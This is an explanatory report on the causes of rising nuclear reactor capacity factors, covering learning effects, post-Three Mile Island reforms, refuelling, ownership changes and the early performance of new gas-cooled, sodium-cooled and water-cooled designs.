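Since the 1970s, economists have tried to separate two kinds of explanation for the rise in American capacity factors. One is better designs, or methods that any plant can copy, which should benefit a new reactor from the start. The other is that each plant's staff slowly learned to run their own reactor, in which case a new reactor's capacity factor should start low and take years to rise. The studies mostly use regressions, which estimate how much an outcome such as the capacity factor changes with one influence while the others stay the same.

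### Learning at a single plant

Joskow and Rozanski (1977), in *The effects of learning by doing on nuclear plant operating reliability*, compared 72 light-water reactors over a single year. They expected a reactor to improve with age for two reasons. Builders leave faults behind, such as badly installed equipment, and operators gradually find and fix them. Staff also get better at running and repairing that particular plant. Both kinds of improvement run out in the end, so the capacity factor should rise quickly at first and then level off. A simple equation with that shape is:

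Capacity factor after *t* years = *C* × e^(−*b*/*t*)

*C* is the level the plant eventually approaches, and *b* sets how long it takes to get there. In the early years *b*/*t* is large and the plant runs far below *C*. As *t* grows, *b*/*t* shrinks towards zero and the capacity factor approaches *C*. The eventual level can itself differ from plant to plant:

*C* = *a* + *d* × design year − *s* × size

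Here *a* is a baseline, *d* is the gain for each year later a reactor was designed, and *s* is the reduction for each extra megawatt of capacity.

Joskow and Rozanski estimated that after two full years a plant still ran at less than 80% of its eventual capacity factor. In the equation above, 80% after two years corresponds to a *b* of about 0.45, which gives 64% after one year, 91% after five and 96% after ten. A plant that eventually reaches a capacity factor of 90% would therefore be at about 72% after two years. Each later year of design added about three percentage points to the capacity factor, but this estimate fell just short of statistical significance, so chance could have produced it. Larger units had lower capacity factors.

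A comparison of reactors within one year can't show any single reactor improving. Older reactors also tended to be smaller and of earlier design, so it is hard to separate the effects of age, size and design. Few large reactors had run for ten years by then, so the "eventual" level was an extrapolation.

The curve also doesn't fit the timing of the later improvement. It rises by only about 2% between a plant's tenth and twentieth years, which would lift a capacity factor of 70% to just under 72%. But the American median rose from 69% in 1988–90 to almost 90% in 2000–2002, when most of the reactors were past their early years. Early learning of this kind is probably real, but something else must have produced most of that rise.

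### Learning from other plants

Staff can also learn from reactors other than their own. A crew that has just replaced a pump at one reactor, for example, should do the job faster at an identical reactor next door. *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power* (Lester and McCabe, 1993) compared light-water reactors in the United States and France to see how much experience carried over between reactors that shared a site, a company or a design.

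France was well placed to gain from this because it had one national operator and mostly multi-unit sites. Davis and Wolfram (2011) point out in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that it also had a single basic design, which was close to a copy of a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor. American utilities had bought from four manufacturers, and even reactors from the same manufacturer differed. Nearly half of American plants had only one reactor. Lester and McCabe concluded that the variety of designs and the scattering of reactors across sites had considerably reduced the performance of American plants.

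It is difficult to say which French advantage mattered most, because France had all of them at once and the comparison covers only two countries. *International Comparison of LWR Performance* (Beckjord, Golay and colleagues, 1987) describes a different mix in West Germany. Twenty-three utilities had a stake in nuclear power there, but a single supplier, Kraftwerk Union (KWU), or one of its parent companies had built every operating light-water reactor. KWU collected reports of operating problems and sent them to all plant managers, who also met ten to twelve times a year. So plants can learn from each other even when many utilities own them, provided someone has the job of passing on the lessons.

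France later lost its lead. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) reports that American reactors had an average availability of 90.8% over 2009–2018, against 75.4% for French reactors. France still had its standardized fleet, so standardization can't be sufficient for high reliability. It may well have helped in the 1980s, before American operators had developed other ways of sharing what they knew.

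### Unplanned outages before and after Three Mile Island

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, accredits training programmes and circulates reports of problems. All the nuclear utilities had joined by the end of 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also ordered changes to control rooms and training, and inspected plants more closely. Between 1979 and 1988 the number of full-scale control room simulators in the industry rose from 12 to 71.

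To see whether performance changed, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, followed 47 reactors that were already in commercial operation before 1976. Their data consist of 5,349 "operating spells", each running from a restart to the next outage. They estimated the risk that a running reactor would have an unplanned outage:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*α* + *βx*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the risk at time *t* after a restart, given that the reactor has run until then. *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline pattern common to all the plants. Earlier research had found that the risk is high in the first days after a restart, settles at a lower level, and rises again late in a long run. The term *α* takes a separate value for each plant in each of three periods, and the economists wanted to compare these values. The term *βx* adjusts for the time since the last refuelling, the length of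 the outage before the restart, and whether the plant was in its first year, when early faults are common.

On average, the risk of an unplanned outage was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49% lower in 1986–91 (95% confidence interval 44% to 54%). Before adjusting for maintenance and timing, the rate fell from roughly ten unplanned outages per year of running to about four, or 58%, so the adjustment makes the improvement somewhat smaller. The plants that had been worst improved most. Palisades in Michigan went from more than twice the 1976–79 average to slightly below it. Some of the improvement at these plants may only reflect earlier bad luck, but luck can't explain why the average for the whole group fell by about half.

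The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The NRC and INPO changed things for every American plant at about the same time, while equipment and staff were also improving for other reasons. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, make the same point about the fall in automatic scrams, from 7.4 per plant in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990. Two details do suggest that the reforms helped. All 47 plants had been running for at least three years when the accident happened, so the improvement wasn't just early learning. And most of it came after 1985, which fits reforms such as training that take years to have an effect.

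Fewer unplanned outages did not immediately mean more electricity. Rust and Rothwell found that forced outages became rarer after the accident but lasted longer, so plants spent a larger share of their time in them. Refuelling outages also grew longer as the NRC required more inspection and maintenance. Stricter regulation probably explains much of the dip in American capacity factors after the accident.

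### Refuelling less often, and faster

Operators responded by planning to refuel every 18 months instead of every 12. Rust and Rothwell modelled this as a monthly choice between running the plant, stopping it for maintenance or refuelling, and closing it for good. Longer intervals mean fewer refuelling outages but a higher risk of breakdown, because the maintenance done during refuelling partly renews the plant. If owners maximize profit, as the model assumes, the best interval was about 12 months before the accident and 18 months after it. That assumption fitted the data much better for the later period, when state regulators had become less willing to let utilities pass higher costs on to customers.

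A 60-day refuelling outage takes up 16.4% of a 12-month cycle but only 10.9% of an 18-month one. Moving from the shorter cycle to the longer one would therefore raise the capacity factor by about 5.5 percentage points if the outage stayed the same length.

Refuelling outages later became much shorter. Benson reports that the American average fell from a high of 80 days in 1997 to 33 days in 2017. For a reactor that refuels every 18 months, that cuts the time lost from 14.6% to 6.0%. This gain of 8.6 percentage points is nearly as large as the whole rise in the American median from the mid-1990s to the 2020s. The comparison slightly overstates the normal improvement because 1997 was an unusually bad year, but shorter refuelling clearly accounts for much of the later gain. These figures don't explain why operators got faster.

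### The effect of unit size

Joskow and Rozanski's finding that large units did worse matters when judging a very large or very small new design. David and colleagues published estimates for each plant, which allow a rough check of it with different data. In the table below, 1.00 is the average risk of an unplanned outage for all 47 reactors in 1976–79.

| Reactor size | Average relative risk, 1976–79 | Average relative risk, 1986–91 |
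|---|---|---|
| Under 700 MW (16 reactors) | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Over 700 MW (31 reactors, then 30) | 1.22 | 0.63 |

The smaller reactors had a little over half the risk of the larger ones in both periods. Each group roughly halved its own risk, so the gap did not close in proportion. (Browns Ferry-1 drops out of the second column because it was shut down throughout.)

This is a large difference, but size may not be the cause. In 1986–91 the five reactors with the lowest risks were all Westinghouse reactors of 524 to 593 MW, at three plants in Wisconsin and Minnesota. They shared a manufacturer and a region as well as a similar size, and good management at a few companies could explain part of the result. An unplanned outage can last less than a day, so a reactor that has twice as many doesn't necessarily lose twice as much output.

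Newer data show no clear penalty for size. In Benson's regression on 552 reactors worldwide, doubling capacity raises availability by 0.8 points, with a 95% range of about −4 to +6. But the regression mostly compares reactors of the same model, which are usually similar in size. Large reactors seem to have been less dependable in the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps because builders scaled them up before they had much experience with smaller ones. A designer can't count on small size alone to make a new reactor reliable.

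### What a change of owner did

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all American power reactors. State regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, so a utility lost little when a reactor stood idle. It ran a more expensive plant instead, and its customers paid the difference. Then many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, owners sold or transferred 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, which earn money only from the power they sell.

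Davis and Wolfram, whose article appeared in final form in 2012, used this to test whether incentives matter. They had each reactor's monthly output from 1970 to 2009, almost 37,000 observations, and measured it as a percentage of design capacity. Their main equation is:

Output = *β* × sold + age effect + reactor effect + month effect + error

"Sold" is 1 for a reactor that has passed to an independent producer and 0 otherwise, so *β* is the effect of the sale. The reactor effect controls for anything permanent about a plant, such as its size or manufacturer. The month effect controls for anything that changed for all reactors together, including national regulation and the general upward trend. *β* therefore measures how much more the sold reactors improved than the unsold ones over the same years.

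Performance improved by 10.2 percentage points more at reactors that were sold than at the others. That difference is the effect of the sale only if the sold reactors would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. Davis and Wolfram argue that this is plausible because states, not reactor owners, made most of the decisions about selling. In every state but Michigan, either all the reactors were sold or none were. The best predictors of which states opened their electricity markets to competition were high electricity prices and liberal politics.

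A more serious difficulty is that owners later sold seven of the ten reactors that had outages of a year or longer in 1996–98, when the NRC was cracking down on poorly run plants. Those reactors would have improved under any owner simply by restarting.

| Reactors and years in the regression | Effect of a sale, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All 103 reactors, 1970–2009 | 10.2 | 6.3 to 14.1 |
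| Without the Northeast | 11.0 | 5.7 to 16.3 |
| Without the years 1996–98 | 8.8 | 4.9 to 12.7 |
| Without the ten reactors with long outages | 8.2 | 4.5 to 11.9 |
| Adjusting for the long outages and the three years after them | 7.4 | 4.5 to 10.3 |

Davis and Wolfram prefer the first figure because independent owners have especially strong reasons to avoid year-long outages. That is a fair argument for counting such outages in general, but it is weaker here because these outages came in a burst of regulatory action just before the sales. About 7 or 8 points seems a safer estimate.

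Part of that gain came from power upgrades rather than reliability, since upgrades also raise output relative to design capacity. Daily records for 1999–2009 separate the two. Sold reactors ran on 3.8% more days, or about two extra weeks a year, and their licensed heat output rose by 1.9% of the original design. When running, they were no closer to full power than unsold reactors. The gain in running time is only just statistically significant. It seems to have come mainly from shorter outages, but the data are too noisy to be sure.

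Zhang (2007), in *Does Electricity Restructuring Work?*, also found a strong positive link between market reform and efficiency at 73 investor-owned American nuclear plants in 1992–98, before any of the sales. New ownership can't explain that link, but the prospect of competition might. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) reproduces the finding that the sales raised output. Because it studies the same sales, it makes a calculation error less likely but adds little evidence about whether the sold reactors were comparable to the unsold ones beforehand.

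The sales also gathered reactors into larger fleets. Davis and Wolfram estimate that each additional reactor run by the same company raised a reactor's output by 0.48 points, though this could be due to chance. Among reactors that never changed hands, the estimate was 0.87 points and statistically significant. Adding a reactor of the same type or from the same manufacturer did not raise output noticeably more than adding any other. This suggests that large operators gained more from general skills, such as planning outages and moving experienced crews between plants, than from knowledge of one design.

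### The worldwide evidence

Selling reactors to independent owners does not seem to be enough on its own to make them reliable. Benson extended the test to almost every commercial reactor in the world, using monthly availability up to 2017. In the United States and Canada, separating privately owned reactors from regulated utilities was associated with a gain of 6.5 to 7.5 points. Elsewhere the gains were modest or absent. In Britain, Spain, Sweden and Finland, the four European countries that opened their markets early, the gain for state-owned reactors was about 4 points and could have been zero.

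Benson's paper is a preliminary draft. Another method, meant to account for governments not choosing reforms at random, gave smaller effects that might be zero, although Benson did not trust its computer code. Comparisons between countries also make ownership look less important. China's state-owned reactors averaged 89.0% availability over 2009–2018. Britain, which opened its electricity market earlier than almost any other country, averaged 74.6%, though most of its reactors are gas-cooled and perhaps harder to run.

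In the same data, availability rose by 0.29 percentage points with each calendar year and by 0.31 points for each year later that construction began. The second figure is a newer estimate of the gain from later designs, and it is about a tenth of the three points per design year that Joskow and Rozanski estimated. A gain of three points a year could not have lasted long, since it would add thirty points in a decade.

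The 0.31 figure is hard to interpret because a reactor's age follows almost directly from the calendar year and the year construction began. In 2010, a reactor begun in 1985 was a later design than one begun in 1975, but it was also roughly ten years younger. The true gain from later design is larger than 0.31 points a year if reactors improve with age, and smaller if they wear out. No regression can fully separate the effects of age, calendar year and construction start year without assuming something about at least one of them.

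Benson also compared reactors of the same model and found that performance was 0.38 points higher for each year that construction started later, or almost four points over ten years. The design was nominally unchanged, so the gain probably reflects fewer construction faults and what builders and operators had learned from the earlier reactors.

### How much each cause explains

Design can explain little of the improvement in American reactors' performance after 1990. Only five of the 103 reactors in Davis and Wolfram's study entered service in the 1990s, so nearly all the improvement took place in existing reactors. Owners replaced parts, but the basic designs stayed the same.

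Change of ownership is the best-supported explanation, because sold plants can be compared with unsold ones, but it accounts for only a small share of the improvement. Average output among those 103 reactors rose from 61% of design capacity in the 1980s to 92% in the 2000s. A gain of 10.2 points at the 48 sold reactors adds 4.8 points to the average for all 103, or about 15% of the rise. A gain of 7.4 points would account for 11%. The true share could be larger if the unsold plants copied the sold plants' methods.

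That leaves most of the rise to be explained by shorter and rarer refuelling outages and fewer breakdowns. The most likely underlying causes are shared training, inspections and the exchange of operating experience through INPO, together with the accumulated experience of staff across the industry. The evidence for these causes is circumstantial because they reached every American plant, leaving no comparison group. Still, it is hard to find another explanation for such a broad improvement in old plants under both kinds of owner.

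Regulation reduced output in the early 1980s but probably raised it afterwards by forcing poorly run plants to improve. It can also reduce output from all reactors of one design at once. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, reactors of the same Soviet type, the RBMK, had availability about 9 points lower than Benson's model otherwise predicts, presumably because of safety changes.

### What a new design inherits and what it has to earn

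Before starting up a new light-water reactor, a company today can draw on much of what the industry learned after 1979, including training methods, maintenance planning, reports of equipment failures elsewhere and the techniques behind 33-day refuelling outages. If the reactor uses fuel similar to that in existing plants, the company can also plan to refuel every 18 months. An experienced operator will be better able to use this knowledge than a company with its first reactor, and the evidence on fleets suggests that this is true even if the operator's other reactors are of a different design.

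The incentive to keep outages short depends on the owner's contract rather than the reactor's design. An owner paid only for delivered power has this incentive from the first day, while a utility that recovers its costs regardless of output has less reason to shorten outages.

Operators have to learn the rest by running the plant. They can't find a badly installed valve by reading reports from other sites, and staff need a refuelling or two before they know which jobs hold up the others. Parts that no earlier reactor used have no failure history, so operators don't yet know how often to inspect them or how many spares to buy. Operators of later plants of the same design can use what the first plant's operators learned.

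How long this takes today is uncertain. On the learning curve from the 1970s, a plant with an eventual capacity factor of 85% would reach 54% after one year and 68% after two. By the mid-1980s, at least one supplier promised more than that. Beckjord and colleagues report that KWU guaranteed 70% availability in the first year and 75% in the second for its Krümmel boiling water reactor, with penalties for falling short. KWU and its parent companies had already built several boiling water reactors, so Krümmel benefited from considerable experience.

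A reactor with a different coolant or fuel would benefit less from the industry's experience. Staff training, outage planning and the turbine hall carry over fairly well, but most of what the industry has learned about pumps, fuel and inspection comes from water-cooled plants. Benson found that 21 reactors outside the five common types had availability 31 percentage points below that of pressurized water reactors. Many of them were small experiments not built to run steadily, so the gap overstates the shortfall to expect from a commercial plant, though a few were large plants meant to sell electricity.

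## How the first plants of new designs performed

Benson's 31-point shortfall for unusual reactor types is an average over plants with very different histories. Among sodium-cooled reactors, Russia's BN-600 has produced 76% of its maximum output over more than forty years, while France's Superphénix produced less than 7% before the government closed it. Individual histories also show which parts failed and how long the repairs took.

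The table covers gas-cooled plants, sodium-cooled plants and new designs of water-cooled plant. Most of the capacity factors come from PRIS or from the World Nuclear Association's reactor database, which draws on PRIS.

| Plant | Net capacity (MW) | On the grid | Capacity factor (%) | Period covered | Costliest known problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort St. Vrain, US | 330 | 1976–1989 | about 15 | whole life | Water leaking into the core |
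| THTR-300, Germany | 296 | 1985–1988 | 41.3 | 11 months | Broken parts in the hot gas duct |
| Dungeness B, UK (two reactors) | 1,090 | 1983–2021 | about −2 | 2020–2021 | Corroded steam pipes |
| HTR-PM, China | 150 (design 200) | 2021– | 29.7 (22.3 on design) | 2024–2025 | Unclear |
| Superphénix, France | 1,200 | 1986–1998 | under 7 | whole life | Licensing disputes after leaks |
| Monju, Japan | 246 | 1995–2017 | at most 1.2 | whole life | Sodium leak and its aftermath |
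| BN-600, Russia | 560 | 1980– | 76.0 | to 2024 | Frequent planned shutdowns |
| BN-800, Russia | 820 | 2015– | 66.9 | to 2024 | Unclear |
| EBR-II, US | about 20 | 1964–1994 | 70–80 | better years | None lasting |
| Taishan 1, China | 1,660 | 2018– | 56.6 | to 2025 | Worn fuel |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 1,575 | 2022– | 77.6 | to 2024 | Long first refuelling |
| Flamanville 3, France | 1,630 | 2024– | too early | | Weld repairs before start-up |
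| Sanmen 1, China | 1,157 | 2018– | 90.8 | to 2023 | None large |
| Haiyang 1, China | 1,170 | 2018– | 89.6 | to 2023 | None large |
| Vogtle 3, US | 1,117 | 2023– | about 94 | first 2.7 years | None large |
| Akademik Lomonosov 1, Russia | 32 | 2019– | 36.2 | to 2024 | Low demand and low availability |
| Akademik Lomonosov 2, Russia | 32 | 2019– | 28.0 | to 2024 | Low demand and low availability |

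PRIS calculates a plant's lifetime capacity factor from the day the owner declares commercial operation. This leaves out trial runs, which can make a new design's performance look better than it was. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Olkiluoto 3*, this Finnish reactor had a lifetime capacity factor of 77.6% at the end of 2024. But it first supplied power in March 2022, 13 months before commercial operation, and counting all its output from then gives 56%.

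The trial period between first power and commercial operation lasted 66 days at Haiyang 1 and almost two years at HTR-PM. Monju never reached commercial operation, so it has no official capacity factor. A buyer who has borrowed to build a plant also pays interest during the trial period.

### Gas-cooled reactors

Gas-cooled reactors use helium or carbon dioxide to carry heat out of a core made largely of graphite. The gas can run much hotter than the water in a light-water reactor, so the plant turns a larger share of its heat into electricity. But it needs large blowers, called circulators, and steam generators that can withstand the higher temperature.

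Fort St. Vrain in Colorado followed a 40 MW helium-cooled reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Fort St. Vrain achieved its first chain reaction in January 1974 but did not begin commercial operation until 1979, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Fort St. Vrain nuclear power plant*. It generated about 5.4 TWh, roughly 15% of what it would have produced by running continuously at its full 330 MW from its first grid connection in December 1976 until it closed in 1989.

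Water caused most of the trouble. It lubricated the circulators' bearings, and some of it repeatedly leaked into the helium and from there into the core. Operators then had to dry out the core before returning to full power, which could take weeks or months. The American Nuclear Society's *Fort St. Vrain in Pictures* also describes a stuck control rod and cracks in a steam header, a large pipe that collects steam from smaller tubes. The owner closed the plant soon after the cracks appeared.

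The neutron physics caused much less trouble. In *Physics Testing at Fort St. Vrain*, Brown, Hackney and colleagues (1987) reviewed tests from the first three fuel cycles and found that they supported the calculations behind the core design. The main surprise in the core was mechanical. In the late 1970s, temperatures in parts of it began to fluctuate because columns of graphite blocks were shifting slightly and changing the gaps that helium flowed through. Operators had to limit the reactor's power until they fitted devices that held the columns together. After the reactor shut down, the owner kept the steam turbine and later added gas turbines to supply it with steam.

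Germany's THTR-300 had a different kind of core, a bed of graphite balls containing fuel. Operators could add and remove balls without stopping the reactor. Its official capacity factor of 41.3%, which looks respectable for a first plant, covers only eleven months. IAEA's *THTR-300* dates commercial operation from June 1987 and lists the reactor as connected to the grid for 1,371 hours in 1988, or 47.2% of the period counted. That period was therefore about 2,900 hours, or January to April, although the IAEA gives the closure date as 29 September.

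A fairer figure comes from the plant's total output. The IAEA lists 2.76 TWh, which is 37% of what the plant could have produced between its first connection in November 1985 and its closure. (The yearly entries add up to only 1.99 TWh, so some output is missing from them.)

THTR-300 stayed shut because components broke in the duct that carried hot helium to the steam generators. The encyclopaedia article *THTR-300* reports 80 incidents in an operating life equivalent to 423 days at full power. According to the article, the long shutdown nearly bankrupted the operating company, which the German government rescued with 92 million marks. The article attributes the closure to cost and to opposition after Chernobyl. An owner with more money might well have repaired the duct and restarted the reactor.

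Dungeness B, on the south coast of England, was the first advanced gas-cooled reactor station Britain ordered. This type uses carbon dioxide as its coolant and has its boilers inside the same concrete vessel as the core. The contractor began work in 1965 and expected to finish in about five years. Engineers then had to redesign the boilers, among other things, and the two reactors entered commercial operation in 1985 and 1989, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Dungeness nuclear power plant*.

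Both reactors stopped in 2018 and never restarted. EDF, which had bought the station, found corrosion in steam pipes and later became concerned about parts of the fuel assemblies. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2021* gives the station's output as minus 0.2 TWh in both 2020 and 2021. The figure is negative because an idle nuclear plant still draws power for cooling and other equipment. EDF announced the closure in June 2021, seven years before the planned closing date.

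The delays at Dungeness B are weaker evidence about gas cooling than they seem, because they came partly from the contractor's mistakes with the boilers. Hinkley Point B and Hunterston B were also advanced gas-cooled stations, but they were ordered later from different contractors and had different detailed designs. Both started up in 1976 and ran for about 46 years.

China's HTR-PM is the only gas-cooled plant in the table still operating. Its two small reactors drive one turbine and use ball-shaped fuel, as THTR-300 did. They followed HTR-10, an experimental reactor near Beijing with a heat output of 10 MW, which reached full power in 2003. World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation* reports that the plant has more than 2,200 sets of first-of-a-kind equipment.

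The plant's designers intended a net output of 200 MW of electricity, but the World Nuclear Association now lists it at 150 MW. The lower rating roughly matches how operators have run it. When commercial operation began in December 2023, each of the two reactors was producing 200 MW of heat, a fifth less than its 250 MW capacity. Reducing the intended electrical output by a fifth gives 160 MW. Nuclear Engineering International reports that both reactors reached full power in December 2022, which probably refers to this reduced level.

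HTR-PM supplied 112 GWh in December 2023, 206 GWh in 2024 and 576 GWh in 2025. Based on a capacity of 150 MW, its capacity factor was 15.6% in 2024, 43.8% in 2025 and 29.7% over the two years together. Based on its design capacity of 200 MW, the figures are 11.7%, 32.9% and 22.3%. The database also shows 86.4 GWh for 2021, but this is almost certainly a placeholder and not a meter reading, because it equals exactly 432 hours of output at 200 MW and only one of the two reactors was connected that year.

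The plant lost output in different ways in the two years. In 2024 it was connected to the grid for most of the year (6,329 hours) but averaged only 33 MW while connected. In 2025 it was connected for about half the year (4,552 hours) but ran fairly well, averaging 127 MW. Its energy availability was 20.7% in 2024, so weak demand can't explain most of that year's shortfall. It is unclear which equipment was responsible, and two years is too short to tell where the capacity factor will settle.

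### Sodium-cooled reactors

Sodium is a metal that melts at 98°C and carries heat very well. It stays liquid at the temperatures inside a reactor without high pressure, and it slows neutrons much less than water does. Designers therefore use it in fast reactors, which can make more plutonium fuel than they consume. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and only a thin tube wall separates the two in the steam generators. It is also opaque, so operators can't see the parts beneath it.

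Superphénix, the largest fast reactor ever built, was first connected to the grid in January 1986 and retired at the end of 1998, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Superphénix nuclear power plant*. Schneider, who coordinates the critical industry survey, writes in *Fast Breeder Reactors in France* that its lifetime capacity factor was under 7%, which is equivalent to less than eleven months at full power in 13 years. He adds that it ran for only about half the time it was officially connected to the grid. For its capacity factor to be that low, it must also have spent much of its running time at low power.

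Superphénix's first long shutdown began in 1987, when sodium leaked from a tank used to store fuel beside the reactor. In July 1990 air got into the sodium through a faulty compressor and contaminated it, and that December snow brought down part of the turbine hall roof. Cleaning the sodium took months, but the reactor did not restart until August 1994, mainly because the government required a new public inquiry and better protection against sodium fires. The reactor ran for most of 1996, its best year, and a newly elected government announced its closure in 1997.

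Monju, a 246 MW Japanese fast reactor, first supplied power on 29 August 1995 and stopped on 8 December, 101 days later, according to the World Nuclear Association. Flowing sodium had vibrated a thermometer's metal sleeve until it snapped, and more than half a tonne of sodium escaped and burned. Nobody was hurt, but the operator concealed video footage of the damage, and the resulting scandal delayed the restart more than the repairs did. Operators restarted the reactor for tests in May 2010, but that August a three-tonne fuel-handling device fell into the reactor vessel. Regulators later found thousands of missed equipment inspections, and in 2016 the government decided to close the plant.

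PRIS has no output figures for Monju, but even if it had run at full power for all 101 days, its capacity factor up to its official closure in December 2017 would be 1.2%.

BN-600 in the Urals had many of the same problems but kept running. Before commercial operation it had leaking fuel and broken steam generator tubes, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Beloyarsk Operating History*. By 1997 operators had counted 27 sodium leaks, 14 of which led to fires. Yet World Nuclear Association's *Beloyarsk 3* (the unit that houses BN-600) lists a capacity factor of 56.5% in 1982, its first full year, and between 72% and 77% in each of the next seven. It fell below 50% only in 1998.

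These figures come from Russia's state-owned operator, so an outside check is useful. The American laboratory gives a capacity factor of 80.3% for 1993, close to the 79.8% in the database, though it isn't clear that the laboratory took its own measurements.

BN-600 succeeded partly because its designers divided its steam generators into many sections with valves between them. When a tube leaked, operators could isolate that section and keep the rest of the plant running. A plant with a few large steam generators loses much more of its capacity when one leaks. Soviet engineers had also been running BN-350, a fast reactor in what is now Kazakhstan, since 1973, and it had suffered serious steam generator leaks.

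The authorities' tolerance of fires mattered at least as much. Japan kept Monju shut for more than 14 years after one sodium fire, while BN-600 had 14 fires and ran at over 70% of capacity in most of the years with fires. A buyer who copies the valves probably can't expect the same tolerance in a country with a stricter regulator or a more sceptical public.

BN-600 was still less productive than a good light-water reactor for most of its life. Operators normally stop it twice a year to refuel, and it typically spent a fifth or more of each year disconnected from the grid. Its average capacity factor was 77% in 2000–2009 and 85% in 2014–2021. A modernization programme that began in 2009 may explain the rise. World Nuclear News' *Russian fast reactor upgrade work completed* reports that the programme added safety systems and that much of the equipment was inspected and replaced. The later figure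 is slightly inflated because the reactor often produced more than its official rating. In 2017 it averaged 573 MW while connected, against a rated 560 MW. The Russian regulator has extended the reactor's licence to 2040, according to Rosatom's *BN-600* (2025).

The organization that built BN-600 built BN-800 next door 35 years later, but the second plant had a lower capacity factor in its early years. BN-800 averaged about 67% over its first eight full years, compared with about 72% for BN-600 at the same age. BN-800's capacity factor fell to 43.0% in 2021 and returned to 72.0% in 2022. World Nuclear Association's *Beloyarsk 4* gives it a lifetime capacity factor of 66.9% at the end of 2024.

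BN-800 is larger than BN-600, and its operators have used it to introduce fuel made from a mixture of plutonium and uranium, which may have reduced its running time somewhat. But even with the experience gained from BN-600, BN-800 did not perform better at first than its predecessor had.

The Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho is the other sodium-cooled success. Its steam turbine produced about 20 MW between 1964 and 1994. *Theory, Design, and Operation of Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactors* (Adams, 1985) includes it among prototypes with long operating experience. Argonne National Laboratory, which ran it, reported capacity factors of 70% to 80% in its better years, even though staff regularly stopped the reactor to load and unload experiments. Its steam generator tubes ran for three decades without a leak. They had double walls, so a crack in one wall did not let water reach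 the sodium.

EBR-II's record is good evidence that a sodium-cooled plant can be reliable, but weaker evidence that a commercial one would be. EBR-II had a sixtieth of Superphénix's electrical output, reactor specialists at a national laboratory ran it, and it did not have to make a profit.

### New water-cooled designs

The EPR and the AP1000 are both pressurized water reactors, the most familiar type in the industry. Framatome and Siemens designed the EPR for high output, with four separate sets of safety equipment. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to cool itself after an accident by gravity and natural circulation, so it needs fewer pumps and valves.

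The first EPR and the first two AP1000s make an unusually good comparison because all three began commercial operation in China between September and December 2018. By the end of 2023, the EPR, Taishan 1, had a lifetime capacity factor of 48.6% (World Nuclear Association, *Taishan 1*). The AP1000s, Sanmen 1 and Haiyang 1, had reached 90.8% and 89.6% (World Nuclear Association, *Sanmen 1* and *Haiyang 1*). Differences in country or period can't explain this gap of about 40 percentage points.

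Taishan 1 started well, with a capacity factor of 82.2% in 2019. Availability that year was 90.8%, which means much of the shortfall had causes other than the plant's condition. In the summer of 2021 its operator shut it down because some fuel rods had leaked radioactive gas into the cooling water. EDF, a part-owner, later said inspections had found mechanical wear in parts of the fuel assemblies. The reactor returned to the grid on 15 August 2022, according to Surf Wiki, and then stopped again for most of 2023.

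Taishan 1 produced 13.8 TWh over 2021–2023. At its 2019 capacity factor it would have produced about 36 TWh, so it lost roughly 22 TWh to the troubles of those years, equal to a year and a half of output at full power. It then stayed connected for every hour of 2024, with a capacity factor of 87.2%, before falling back to 67.0% in 2025. This record is almost the opposite of the low start and steady improvement we would expect from earlier studies of learning. Fuel wear takes time to develop, so we can learn little about it from a good first year.

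Olkiluoto 3's worst problems came during its trial period. Workers found loose material in the turbine's steam reheater in the spring of 2022 and cracks in the feedwater pumps that autumn. The reactor was connected to the grid for only 2,145 hours that year. It began commercial operation in April 2023 after a 30-day trial run, according to *Finland's EPR "Olkiluoto-3" starts commercial operation*, an article by GRS, a German nuclear safety organization.

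The reactor's capacity factor was 88.8% for the rest of 2023 and 70.0% in 2024. It was disconnected for 79 days in 2024, mostly for its first refuelling, which took about twice as long as planned. In both years availability was six to eight percentage points higher than the capacity factor, partly because the operator cut output when Nordic power prices were low.

Flamanville 3 in France took 17 years to build and first supplied power on 21 December 2024, according to World Nuclear Association's *Flamanville 3*. Repairing faulty welds in its main steam pipes took from August 2020 to May 2023, according to Framatome's *Flamanville 3 is France's first generation III+ EPR*. EDF kept the reactor off for several months in 2025 while it worked on valves, and the reactor reached full power only that December. EDF planned a long first inspection from autumn 2026, when it would replace the reactor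 vessel's lid, whose steel contained too much carbon. These outages will keep the reactor's early capacity factors low even if nothing else breaks.

The first AP1000s had no such trouble. Sanmen 1 and Haiyang 1 never had a full-year capacity factor below 85% up to 2023. In their first full year, they reached a level that American plants of the 1970s took decades to reach. Haiyang 1 has been rated above its original design capacity of 1,126 MW, and its lifetime capacity factor would be 93% if measured against that original figure.

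Sanmen 2 shut down in March 2019 because of a defect in one of its coolant pumps, and the manufacturer had to ship a replacement from the United States, according to Wikwiand's *Sanmen Nuclear Power Station*. The AP1000's pumps have their motors sealed inside the cooling system, which removes a common source of leaks but makes the pumps hard to repair in place. Three of the pumps had already gone back to the United States in 2013 because of problems with blade quality. Sanmen 1 used the same type of pump, so its good record may be partly luck.

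Vogtle 3 in Georgia was the first AP1000 in the United States but the fifth in the world, after four in China. It ran at 99.3% of capacity in its first five months of commercial operation, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Vogtle 3*. NukeWorker's *Vogtle 3*, which compiles the NRC's daily status reports, showed it at full power in mid-November 2026.

NukeWorker also reports that the reactor generated 24.9 TWh in its first 2.7 years, a period that included two refuellings and 465 days of continuous operation. If that is net output since commercial operation began, the capacity factor is about 94%. The site lists 73.3%, which would mean only 19.4 TWh. It also lists the plant's construction time as 49.1 years, so its calculated figures deserve little trust.

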